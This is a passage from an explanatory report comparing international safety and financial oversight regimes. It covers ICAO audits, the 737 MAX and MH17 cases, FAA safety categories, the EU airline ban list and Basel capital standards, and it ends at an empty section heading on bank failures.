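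Accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight areas that ICAO audits, at 56.1%. ICAO reports that only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority. More than half lack the legal provisions to protect records such as cockpit voice recordings. Only 38% have an effective process for investigating serious incidents, which are near misses that an authority could learn from before anyone dies.

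### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia published its preliminary report within the month that Annex 13 allows. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS had reacted to a false reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

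The FAA had certified the design in 2017, after delegating much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees. Other authorities accepted the American approval, in some cases after a limited review. They did so mainly under agreements with the FAA, since Article 33 covers certificates for individual aircraft, not design approvals. Ethiopia, for example, relied on the American work when it issued the airworthiness certificate for its own aircraft. Few countries could have repeated that work, because few have engineers who can assess a new airliner.

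A panel of American and foreign experts convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that separate groups in the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments, so staff had struggled to understand what the system could do. An ICAO oversight audit was unlikely to catch this, because its auditors do not reassess the safety of a particular design.

China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The FAA told other authorities the same day that the aircraft was still airworthy. Britain and the EU suspended flights on 12 March, Canada followed on 13 March, and the United States grounded the aircraft later that day. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, but European regulators waited until January 2021, after their own review, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

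Mutual recognition had spread one regulator's mistake around the world. Each government could still close its own airspace within days, without asking ICAO or the United States, and this limited the damage.

### Flight MH17

A surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council, which can rule on disputes about the Convention. They relied on Article 3 bis, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

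Russia stopped taking part in 2024, complaining of bias and of ICAO's refusal to carry out its own investigation, according to *МИД России*, a report in the Moscow business newspaper Коммерсантъ. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had breached its obligations, and it issued its formal decision on 30 June. ICAO described this as the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. Ukrainska Pravda's *UN aviation agency recognises Russia's responsibility for shooting down flight MH17* (2025) reported that the next step was to settle the form of reparation, starting with an order to negotiate.

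Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. The Moscow Times (2025) quotes its argument that the Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict". Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in war, and *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) examines whether an aggressor can rely on it. Russia filed its full written case on 29 June 2026, according to *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. In the same report, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova objected that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges. She is right about the Council, but Russia accepted that arrangement when it joined the Convention. The case was still pending in November 2026, according to the news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН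 намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

Under Article 86 of the Convention, Russia's appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court rules, so Russia is not yet in default. Russia may face diplomatic consequences sooner. It did not stand for any of the new Council seats in November 2026. Ukraine's government attributed this to pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European countries, according to Інтерфакс-Україна's *РФ відмовилася від балотування до Ради ІСАО*. If Russia loses its appeal and still refuses to comply, ICAO's members can suspend its vote, but ICAO cannot make it pay the victims' families.

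## How the US and the EU restrict airlines from countries with weak oversight

ICAO can report that a national authority supervises its airlines badly, but it cannot close any airspace to them. The United States and the European Union can close theirs, and many foreign airlines want to fly to both. The US grades each foreign authority and, if the authority fails, stops its airlines from expanding in the American market. The EU bans individual airlines or all of a country's airlines.

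### The American assessments

The FAA set up its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme in August 1992, seven years before ICAO began its own audits. According to the FAA's overview, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the programme covers a country only if its airlines fly to the United States, want to start, or have a code-share with a US airline. In a code-share, one airline sells seats under its own name on another airline's flight, so a passenger can buy a ticket from a US airline and travel on a foreign one.

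A first assessment has five steps.

1. An airline applies to the US Department of Transportation to fly to the United States or to code-share with a US airline. The department asks the FAA whether the airline's home authority is up to the job.
2. The FAA sends a team, usually for a week, which includes safety inspectors and an aviation lawyer. Its checklist follows ICAO's eight critical elements but covers only personnel licensing, flight operations and airworthiness.
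3. The team writes a report. If the authority falls short, the FAA calls it to "final discussions", where it can show what it has fixed since the visit.
4. The FAA puts the country in Category 1 if the authority meets ICAO's standards on all eight elements, and in Category 2 if it fails on even one.
5. The FAA publishes the result.

The FAA can also reassess a country at any time, and it can replace the visit with other reliable evidence.

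The pass mark makes the American grade stricter than ICAO's score, in which strong areas make up for weak ones. An authority could satisfy 90% of ICAO's questions and still be rated Category 2 for having too few inspectors.

An airline from a Category 2 country can keep its existing US flights but cannot add more. Suppose a country has one airline with 14 weekly flights to the United States and another about to launch its first. After a downgrade, the first can keep its 14 flights, but the second cannot start service. The restriction therefore hurts airlines new to the US market most, and it may protect the established airline from a domestic competitor.

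How the FAA treats code-shares is less clear. Its overview describes a freeze at existing levels. But *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) states that US airlines could "resume" selling tickets under their own names on Mexican flights when Mexico returned to Category 1, which suggests that those sales had stopped.

The restrictions are based partly on the Chicago Convention, which lets a country refuse any scheduled international flight, and partly on US air agreements with other governments. The standard US agreement lets either government request talks about the other's safety standards. If the other government does not correct a problem within a reasonable time, the government that requested the talks can limit or revoke permission for the other's airlines to fly. It can do so without talks if immediate action is essential. The FAA tests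 foreign authorities against ICAO's standards rather than its own regulations, so it can argue that it is only holding governments to rules they have already accepted.

### The policy changes of 2022 and 2024

In September 2022 the FAA tried to make the programme faster. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, it described a risk analysis it would run on every rated country at least once a year. The inputs included ICAO's findings, inspections of aircraft on the ground, complaints from other authorities and the time since the last assessment.

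The more controversial part was probably that restrictions would start earlier. The FAA would freeze a country's US flights and code-shares as soon as it told the country's aviation authority that a reassessment was coming. It would also stop accepting the authority's approvals under some bilateral safety agreements. Airlines would face restrictions during the reassessment even if the authority later passed. The FAA argued that this would protect passengers and remove outside pressure to delay.

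The FAA suspended the policy in August 2024, citing "inquiries and questions", and went back to its 2013 rules. Its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) proposed a milder policy for public comment. A country awaiting reassessment would get an asterisk beside its Category 1 rating to notify travellers, but there would be no automatic freeze on its flights. The FAA would have to start final discussions with the country's aviation authority within 90 days of notifying it of a fault, and give it written findings at least 15 days before those discussions. The FAA could still act immediately on a known danger.

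Both versions would also have removed a country from the public list after two years without US flights, code-shares or FAA help, down from four years under the 2013 rules. In 2022 the FAA explained that a rating is unreliable after two years unless FAA staff are in regular contact with the country's aviation authority. An old rating may give travellers false confidence in a Category 1 country or penalise a Category 2 country that has since improved.

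US Congress' *Public Law 118–63*, which renewed the FAA's powers in May 2024, has a section on the programme. The US Code's *Aviation safety oversight measures carried out by foreign countries* now requires assessments "on a regular basis".

### India, Mexico and Thailand

The time that a country spends in Category 2 varies widely.

| Country | Downgraded | Restored | Time in Category 2 | Latest assessment |
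|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 1 year 3 months | November 2026, result pending |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years 4 months | August 2026, final result due February 2027 |
| Thailand | 2015 | April 2025 | About a decade | The one that led to its upgrade |

ICAO auditors raised two significant safety concerns about India in December 2012, over flight operations and airworthiness. ICAO confirmed in August 2013 that India had resolved both, according to PTI's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). But the concerns had alarmed the FAA, which sent its own team in September, followed up in December and downgraded India in January 2014. Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight* attributes the downgrade mainly to a shortage of full-time flight operations inspectors.

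ICAO and the FAA could both have been right, because a government can fix the particular failures that put flights at immediate risk and still employ too few inspectors to catch later ones. Indian airlines kept their US flights, under closer American surveillance, but could not add any until the FAA restored India's Category 1 rating in April 2015.

The FAA assessed India again in October 2021 but did not announce until April 2023 that India would keep its rating. The next team visited on 16–20 November 2026, the year after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad and killed 260 people. PTI expects the outcome to take at least a few months. Before the visit, India's aviation authority carried out two rounds of inspections that concentrated on Air India and IndiGo, told the airlines about serious problems and planned a final round covering every carrier. The prospect of an American audit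 evidently made the authority inspect more, but it is less reassuring that inspectors were still finding serious problems weeks before the auditors were due.

Mexico recovered with a good deal of help from FAA experts, who travelled there several times under technical assistance agreements to work on the faults behind the downgrade. The August 2026 assessment left Mexico in Category 1 for the time being, but adn Noticias (2026) reports that the team made 21 observations on a checklist of 339 items. They concern surveillance, the updating of rules and manuals, and programmes for inspection, training and staffing. If each observation counts against one item, Mexico satisfied 318 of them, or about 94%. That would be an excellent score by ICAO's method, but under the FAA's rule Mexico could still lose the rating in February if it leaves a few faults open.

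Thailand took much longer to regain its US rating. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) attributes the 2015 downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods. Thailand resolved a significant safety concern from ICAO in 2017 and hoped to regain Category 1 by 2018, but did not do so until April 2025.

Thai Airways flew to New York and Los Angeles until late 2015. Once those flights ended, it had no US service, so the freeze on expansion kept it from returning. The loss does not seem to have been large enough to force quick reform. Thailand received more than 35 million foreign tourists in 2024, while its airlines were still shut out of the US market.

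### The EU Air Safety List

The EU adopted its own system in Regulation 2111/2005 and published the first Air Safety List in 2006. The European Commission decides which airlines go on the list. It takes advice from the Air Safety Committee, made up of aviation safety experts from every member state, with technical support from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The committee normally meets two or three times a year to consider changes. A member state can request an update, and a special procedure covers emergencies.

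An airline on the main part of the list, Annex A, cannot fly to, from or over the EU. This is harsher than Category 2, because the airline loses its existing flights. Annex B covers airlines that can still fly there under certain conditions. Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, for example, can use only some types of aircraft.

The European Commission can ban a single airline for its own faults or every airline from a country whose authority cannot supervise them properly. A country-wide ban applies even to airlines that the Commission's list does not name. Eze (2026), in *European Union Maintains Aviation Safety Restrictions on 12 African Countries*, reports that Liberia and Sierra Leone are under such bans although the list names no carrier from either. The Commission can exempt airlines it considers safe despite a weak authority at home. It exempts two from Angola, the national carrier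 TAAG and Heli Malongo.

A foreign airline needs a safety permit from EASA, known as third-country operator authorisation, before it can fly commercially to the EU. A refusal can lead the Commission to ban that airline alone. In June 2026 the Commission added Air Express Algeria to its list of banned airlines after EASA had refused it a permit on safety grounds, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). The ban did not affect Air Algérie, the national airline. The list can also include airlines that have never applied for a permit, to warn people who travel outside Europe.

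The June 2026 revision was the 48th. The Brussels Times gives the total as 154 banned airlines, which fall into three groups:

- 126 airlines from 16 countries whose authorities the Commission considers inadequate
- 22 airlines from Russia
- six airlines banned individually, from Algeria, Zimbabwe, Venezuela, Iran and Iraq

KT Press reported the same totals in November 2026, so the June list was apparently still current. The Commission added Tanzania and Suriname in June 2025. Tanzania has the most named airlines, at 34.

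The same revision removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines, which had been on the list since it began. The Commission cited the country's progress in safety oversight over 20 years. The trade publication ch-aviation (2026) reports that the Kyrgyz authority had recently suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to get off the list. The suspensions suggest that the authority had become willing to use its powers against domestic firms. They also made its job easier by leaving fewer airlines to oversee.

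Nepal has been on the EU's list since December 2013. One main obstacle to its removal is that the same authority regulates aviation and provides aviation services, so it has to police itself. The government aimed to leave the list by mid-January 2027 and drafted two bills to separate the functions. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's EU air safety delisting plan at risk as aviation bills stall* (2026) reports that the bills reached the lower house only a few hours before Parliament's session ended in early October. Nepal was still on the list on 4 December, when the news site Online Khabar reported the aviation minister's claim that legal and diplomatic efforts had intensified.

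### Whether the restrictions make flying safer

The FAA's main statistic is that 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022, whereas its first assessments, up to 1994, found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities. The FAA called this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness".

That comparison is weak because ICAO's audits, better training and economic growth could all have improved national authorities over the same 28 years. The set of countries also changed, because the FAA removes those that no longer have US air links or much contact with the agency. Suppose the FAA rates 100 countries and puts 20 in Category 2. If ten of the 20 lose their US links and are removed, the share in Category 1 rises from 80% to 89% without any authority having improved. The FAA also removes inactive Category 1 countries, so the actual bias could be smaller.

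The Commission makes a different claim, that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight so that their airlines stay off the list. This is plausible and would be an important benefit, but the list records only the cases where scrutiny did not keep airlines off it. To test the claim, researchers would need to know which countries the Air Safety Committee had questioned and how they compared with similar countries it had not questioned.

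Accident figures are also hard to use. *Världens mest osäkra flygbolag* (2026), a count by the Swedish newspaper Dagens PS, found at least 31 fatal accidents since 2016 among the 154 banned airlines, with more than 400 deaths. Nepal's airlines had 15 of the accidents, in which 176 people died, and airlines from the Democratic Republic of the Congo had seven. Ten of the other countries under country-wide bans had no recorded fatal accident among their named airlines. Of the six airlines banned individually, only Iran Aseman had one.

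The count is evidence that several of the listed countries have serious safety problems. It does not measure risk per flight, and it probably misses accidents at small operators. It is also weak evidence about the effect of a ban, because it includes accidents that happened before the airline was listed. For example, a plane operated by Tanzania's Precision Air crashed into Lake Victoria in November 2022, more than two years before the EU acted against the country. The Nepalese accidents are more informative because they all happened after the ban. They show that a ban can last for years without making flying in a country safe, although Nepal's mountains would make flying there dangerous under any regulator.

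Fatal accidents are so rare that even a careful study would struggle to measure the effect of restrictions. If a country's airlines make 50,000 flights a year and have two fatal accidents per million flights, they will average one every ten years. If reforms halved the risk, they would average one every twenty years, and a study of that country alone could not detect the improvement within a reasonable time. A convincing study would have to pool many countries and compare them with others that had similar records but were not restricted.

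The best evidence on these restrictions concerns how governments respond to them. Kyrgyzstan suspended airlines, Nepal drafted laws, and India stepped up inspections before the FAA arrived. In each case, journalists connected the action to a foreign rating. This is reasonable evidence that governments respond when market access is at stake, but not that passengers are safer. Thailand and Nepal also show that reform may not follow for a decade or more. Enforcing AI rules through market access could have similarly mixed results.

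It is clearer that these restrictions reduce traffic than by how much. Category 2 blocks growth and an EU ban removes flights, but the number of flights an airline would otherwise have operated depends on demand, aircraft and money. Thai Airways' absence from the United States, for example, may partly reflect commercial decisions.

### Politics, cost and loopholes

Critics can object that powerful governments choose their targets for political reasons. Russia is the obvious example on the EU list. According to Dagens PS, the Commission says it banned 22 Russian airlines because Russia kept more than 500 leased Western-built aircraft after invading Ukraine and re-registered them at home, which left them without valid airworthiness certificates. The safety problem is real, but it grew out of the war and the sanctions that followed.

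The Commission maintains that it lists airlines on safety grounds. A survey it published with the June update found that 75% of Europeans trust the EU to do so without political or economic influence, according to Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety*. That figure measures the list's reputation, not its neutrality. The survey also found that only 12% check the list before flying, so most travellers do not use it as the warning the Commission intends.

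The FAA has downgraded India, Mexico and Thailand, all of which have close relations with Washington, which suggests that it does not simply spare friendly countries. Mexico's downgrade also restricted what US airlines could sell. But politics could still affect which countries the FAA examines first. The risk factors in its 2022 policy included the Department of Transportation's "administrative emphasis items" and inquiries from Congress, alongside technical evidence.

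The burden on poor states is easier to document. Twelve of the 16 countries under EU-wide bans are in Africa, and their authorities must find the money for inspectors, training and new systems while their airlines lose access to a rich market. A well-run airline can also be banned because of its government's failings, since bans like Tanzania's cover all of a country's airlines. The Commission has made exceptions for two Angolan airlines, but an airline has to persuade the Commission that it deserves one.

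Part of the concentration in Africa reflects higher risk. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, more than six times the European rate, according to figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, cited by Dagens PS. The figure covers the whole continent, including countries that the EU has not banned, so it cannot justify any particular listing. The US and the EU also say that they help countries improve. The FAA sent experts to Mexico, and The Kathmandu Post's *EU expands aviation safety partnership with Nepal* (2026) reports that Kathmandu was to host two regional aviation initiatives while the EU reviewed Nepal's reforms. This help is useful, but a government that cannot afford to keep its inspectors will lose the benefit after the foreign experts leave.

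Airlines can partly get around an EU ban through a wet lease, in which one airline rents an aircraft and its crew from another. The Commission lets a banned airline sell flights to Europe on aircraft wet-leased from an approved carrier, even in the banned airline's own colours, provided the flights meet the relevant safety standards. Passengers then get an aircraft and crew under better supervision, which answers the safety objection reasonably well. But the arrangement reduces the pressure on the banned airline's government, because the airline can pay to stay in the European market.

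Neither programme covers most of the flights that a weak authority oversees. The FAA says that it has no authority over a foreign airline's domestic flights or its flights to third countries, and that its categories do not apply to them. Most of the 15 fatal accidents Nepal's airlines have had since 2016 involved helicopters and small aircraft. The EU could list the operators and warn tourists, but it could not stop the flights. Restrictions on international service help domestic passengers only if the government responds by improving the whole authority. India, for example, would have to do this to hire enough inspectors.

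A final complaint, that nobody rates the raters, is not literally true, because ICAO audits the United States and EU members too, using the standards the FAA applies to other countries. But a poor ICAO result would not automatically restrict American airlines in the way that a Category 2 rating restricts foreign ones. The FAA's mistakes over the 737 MAX did not affect its power to grade other authorities, although other countries did close their airspace to the aircraft. In Europe, the Air Safety Committee at least brings experts from every member state into the decision, which makes it harder for one government to use it to pursue a grievance.

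The standard US air agreement gives both governments the same right to question and restrict each other's airlines. A small country that used it against the United States would probably lose more visitors and trade than the United States would, so the right is much more useful to the larger market.

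## Bank capital standards and the supervisors who apply them

Banking also links market access to the quality of a foreign regulator, but without a treaty like the Chicago Convention. Although the Basel Committee's standards are voluntary, more than 100 countries adopted its 1988 capital accord, and most of them had no seat on the committee.

### A committee without legal power

When the Basel Committee admits new members, it considers how important their countries' banks are to international finance. Until 2009 its members came from 13 countries, all rich. After the financial crisis it admitted China, India, Brazil and others, but most of the world's bank supervisors are still not members, and the committee only consults them.

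Specialists from the Basel Committee's member institutions draft standards in working groups. The committee must publish each draft for comment, normally for 90 days, and it publishes each comment unless the sender asks for confidentiality. Under the committee's charter, members decide by consensus and send major decisions to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. The consensus rule lets a determined member hold up a standard more easily than at ICAO, where two-thirds of the Council can pass one.

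Delegates must be senior enough to commit their own institutions, but a central bank official cannot commit a parliament. In the EU, the European Parliament and the member governments pass the main law on bank capital. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency write the rules after their own public consultation. Banks that lose an argument in Basel can therefore raise it again at home, often with people who took no part in negotiating the original agreement.

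The standards are minimums, so a country can be stricter. The committee writes them for internationally active banks, and each country has considerable freedom to decide which of its banks qualify.

### What the capital ratio requires

A bank's capital is mostly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. It doesn't have to repay this money, so losses reduce capital before they reach depositors. The central Basel standard sets a minimum for this ratio:

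**Capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets**

If a bank has 100 billion of corporate loans and 100 billion of mortgages, and the standard risk weights are 100% for the corporate loans and 30% for the mortgages, its risk-weighted assets are 100 billion plus 30 billion, or 130 billion. Basel III, the set of standards that followed the 2008 crisis, requires common equity of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of another 2.5%. The bank therefore needs common equity of 7% of 130 billion, or 9.1 billion.

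Large banks can often use their own models instead, if their supervisor approves. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes the two versions for corporate loans. In the basic version, a bank estimates only how likely each borrower is to default. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default and how much of that debt the bank will lose. A formula in the rules turns these estimates into a risk weight. If the bank's models produce risk-weighted assets of 65 billion, half the standard figure, it needs only 4.55 billion of capital for the same loans.

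Some of that difference may be real, because a bank knows more about its borrowers than a table of standard weights can capture. But the bank also has a reason to underestimate the risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied individual German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) and found that banks using models systematically underreported risk, especially the banks with the most to gain from doing so.

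In response, the committee agreed on an output floor in 2017. A bank's modelled risk-weighted assets cannot count as less than 72.5% of the standard figure. In the example, the floor is 72.5% of 130 billion, or 94.25 billion, and the bank needs about 6.6 billion of capital.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 7% | Capital as a share of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 130bn | 9.1bn | 4.6% |
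| Own models, no floor | 65bn | 4.55bn | 2.3% |
| Own models with the floor | 94.25bn | about 6.6bn | 3.3% |

A country that drops the floor lets this bank operate with about 2 billion less capital, a cut of 31%. The bank could pay that money to its shareholders, or it could keep the full 6.6 billion and expand its lending by 45%, to 290 billion, while a competitor in a country with the floor stayed at 200 billion.

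A separate Basel rule, the leverage ratio, would limit the expansion. It requires capital of at least 3% of total exposures regardless of risk, or 8.7 billion on loans of 290 billion. The bank could meet part of this with bonds that absorb losses, which are usually cheaper than equity.

The 2017 agreement also restricted where banks can use the models. According to CEPS, banks can no longer use the advanced version for loans to other banks or to companies with annual revenue above €500 million. They cannot use models for shareholdings at all.

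### Home and host supervisors

A capital ratio means little if a bank can put its losses in a subsidiary that nobody examines. The 1975 Concordat, the committee's response to Herstatt, was meant to prevent this by dividing supervision between home and host countries. A foreign branch is legally part of the parent bank, so the home supervisor was mainly responsible for its solvency. A subsidiary is a separate company under local law, so the host supervisor took the lead there. Hosts were also mainly responsible for checking that branches and subsidiaries had enough cash to meet their obligations.

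This left open who should supervise the whole group. In 1983 the committee revised the Concordat to recommend consolidated supervision, in which the home authority examines a bank together with all its foreign offices and subsidiaries. But a bank could still choose a home country whose supervisor was unable to do this.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg, separate banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and offices in about 70 countries. Its managers ran the business largely from London. Until 1987, one accounting firm audited the Luxembourg bank and another audited the Cayman one, so neither saw all the accounts. Luxembourg was formally the home supervisor, although BCCI did almost all its business elsewhere. Several supervisors began meeting in the late 1980s to share what they knew, but by then BCCI had been hiding losses for years.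 On 5 July 1991, authorities in several countries closed its offices after auditors told the Bank of England of fraud on a huge scale.

In July 1992 the Basel Committee issued four minimum standards:

1. A home authority that is capable of consolidated supervision should supervise every international bank.
2. A bank should get the consent of both its home and host authorities before it opens a foreign office.
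3. The home authority should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If the host authority finds that a bank does not meet these conditions, it can restrict the bank or refuse to let it in.

The fourth standard resembles the American aviation ratings, because a bank can lose access to a market through the failings of its home regulator. The US Congress had already put a similar idea into law in December 1991, when it passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act after BCCI had secretly taken control of First American, a bank in Washington. The Act required foreign banks to get the Fed's approval before opening a US branch, and to show that their home authorities supervised them comprehensively on a consolidated basis. Congress relaxed the test in 1996, so that the Fed could also approve a bank whose home authorities were actively working towards such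 supervision.

In 2007, the Fed allowed China Merchants Bank to open a New York branch under the relaxed test. It first found that a Chinese bank met the full test in May 2012, when it considered an application by the state-owned bank ICBC to buy a small American bank. The Fed makes its finding when a particular bank applies, whereas the FAA puts countries into public categories. The Fed's approach is less embarrassing for the foreign government but also puts less pressure on it to reform.

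### Grading national rules

The committee began the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012 to check its members. A team of supervisors from other countries compares a member's rules with the Basel text, provision by provision, and estimates how much each difference could change banks' reported capital. The committee then publishes one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
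| Compliant | The rules contain all the minimum provisions, with no material differences |
| Largely compliant | The rules fall short only on minor provisions, with a limited effect |
| Materially non-compliant | The rules omit key provisions, or the differences could materially affect stability or fair competition |
| Non-compliant | The member has not adopted the standard, or the differences could have a severe effect |

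In December 2014 the committee graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant and the American ones largely compliant. The EU had exempted banks' derivatives with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments from a capital charge for the risk that a counterparty's credit weakens. That part of its rules received the lowest grade. The assessors also objected to the EU's rules on credit risk measured with banks' own models, including lower capital requirements for loans to small businesses and generous treatment of government debt.

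The two materially non-compliant parts of the American rules covered securitisations, which are bundles of loans sold as securities, and the standard method for trading risk. The Basel text relied on credit ratings for securitisations, but after the 2008 crisis Congress had told US agencies to stop using ratings. American officials could not have complied fully without a change in the law.

Neither grade had much visible effect on the main disputes. The EU widened its small-business discount in 2019 and kept the derivatives exemption in its next major capital law, which took effect in 2025. The United States kept its ban on ratings. No other member closed its market to European banks, and the committee could not impose penalties.

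RCAP probably has more effect before it issues a grade than after. Members can correct their rules during an assessment, and several did, including Switzerland and Brazil. They were often correcting technical gaps that a supervisor could close with a new regulation. The EU's exemptions, in contrast, had survived negotiations between its Parliament and governments, and had the support of businesses and banks.

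The programme also has a narrower scope than an ICAO audit. It mainly reviews the text of the rules and does little to check whether anyone enforces them. RCAP might therefore grade a country with a perfect capital rule compliant even if its supervisor is too timid to apply it. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examine supervisors' powers, staff and practice in separate assessments, which use a different Basel text, the Core Principles.

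### The last part of Basel III

Central bank governors and heads of supervision endorsed the final part of Basel III, including the output floor, in December 2017. Members were supposed to apply it from January 2022, but the committee gave them another year when the pandemic began. Most of the largest markets missed the new date.

The EU applied most of the package in January 2025, with the floor rising gradually until 2030. It twice postponed the new rules on trading risk, to January 2027. Britain moved its general start date to January 2027 and gave banks another year for the part that covers trading models. Officials in both places cited uncertainty about American plans. Neither wanted its banks to face higher requirements than their American competitors, so each American delay gave them a reason to wait.

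The American agencies' first proposal, in July 2023, would have increased capital requirements by an estimated 16% across the affected bank holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The plan differed significantly from the international text and failed because of opposition from Congress, banks and some of the Fed's own governors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). A softer plan in 2024 would have raised requirements by 9% for the largest banks, but it never became a rule either.

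The agencies started again on 19 March 2026 with three proposals. This time they expected total capital in the banking system to "modestly decrease" but stay well above its level before the financial crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports estimated cuts in required common equity of 4.8% for the biggest banks, 5.2% for midsize banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. The cut for the biggest banks is about $42.1 billion, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*.

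According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the 4.8% cut reflects not only Basel III but also changes to the Fed's stress tests and to the surcharge on banks whose failure would threaten the whole financial system. Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026) gives a cut of only 2.4% for the largest banks, but that figure may leave out the stress tests. In *US Basel III Proposals Mark Major Step In Completing Global Banking Reforms* (2026), the head of regulation at the European banking lobby AFME expected the Basel changes to raise requirements for the largest US banks and the new surcharge to broadly offset the increase. A government can therefore adopt an international standard and cancel much of its effect through a domestic rule that the standard does not cover.

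The agencies also left out the output floor. Risk.net's *US blows the floors off Basel III* points out that American regulators had fought hard to include it in the 2017 agreement. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had led its work on the 2023 proposal, criticised the "downward deviations" from Basel. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards. The Fed voted 6–1 for the package, with Barr opposed, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

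The missing floor matters less for loans than for trading. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for credit risk. Under the standard weights, the bank in the example would need 9.1 billion, well above the 6.6 billion that the floor would require. The proposals would still allow models for trading risk, where the floor would have limited how far a bank could reduce its requirement. In its limits on models, the United States would be stricter than Basel for loans and looser for trading.

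European banks noticed the second part, and Bloomberg's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported the day after the announcement that it was fuelling calls for the EU to do the same. The fear of losing business to foreign competitors helped to produce the 1988 accord, but it can also lower the common minimum once a large member departs from it.

The US rule was not final at the start of December 2026. *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to vote by the end of the month. Banks were still lobbying over a plan to make them hold capital against 10% of unused credit lines that they can cancel at any time, such as those on credit cards. They currently hold none against these lines. But bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the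 final text, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

A vote may not settle when banks must comply. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, point out that the proposal has no compliance deadline, which makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get the money and staff they need to prepare. In a lawsuit, the campaign group Better Markets accuses Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of Wall Street banks to shape the rules. In November the Fed asked a judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was premature because the rules were still pending, according to Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*.

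### Whether reviews or markets change national rules

The history of RCAP suggests that peer review can correct small differences but is much less effective against a large economy with a settled political preference. Its effect is hard to estimate more precisely because members knew the assessments were coming and may have written better rules in advance, which would not show up as corrections. They may also have made some of the corrections without the assessments.

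There is more evidence for the influence of market pressure, particularly outside the Basel Committee. In *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), Emily Jones and colleagues examined ten countries and the West African monetary union, and found that governments often adopted Basel standards to reassure foreign investors, or to help domestic banks expand abroad and satisfy supervisors there. Advice from the IMF and the World Bank also mattered. Some of these countries had few banks complex enough to need the more elaborate standards. Some adopted rules that their supervisors then did little to enforce, and investors can see a new regulation much more easily than the quality of bank inspections.

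A good assessment of a country's bank supervision does not clearly mean that its banks are safer. *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011) compared countries' compliance with the Core Principles with the financial health of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries and found no robust relationship. The comparison could have missed a real benefit if assessors judged compliance differently, or if countries with fragile banks worked harder on supervision. Still, the result is a reason for caution in treating an audit score as a measure of safety.

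Investors can also make banks hold more capital than the law requires, because a bank with a thin buffer pays more to borrow. This may soften the effect of the American cuts. Bloomberg reported that the rating agency Fitch did not expect capital to fall sharply in the near term, but warned that gradual easing across several rules could erode banks' buffers over the following years.

### Northern Rock, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

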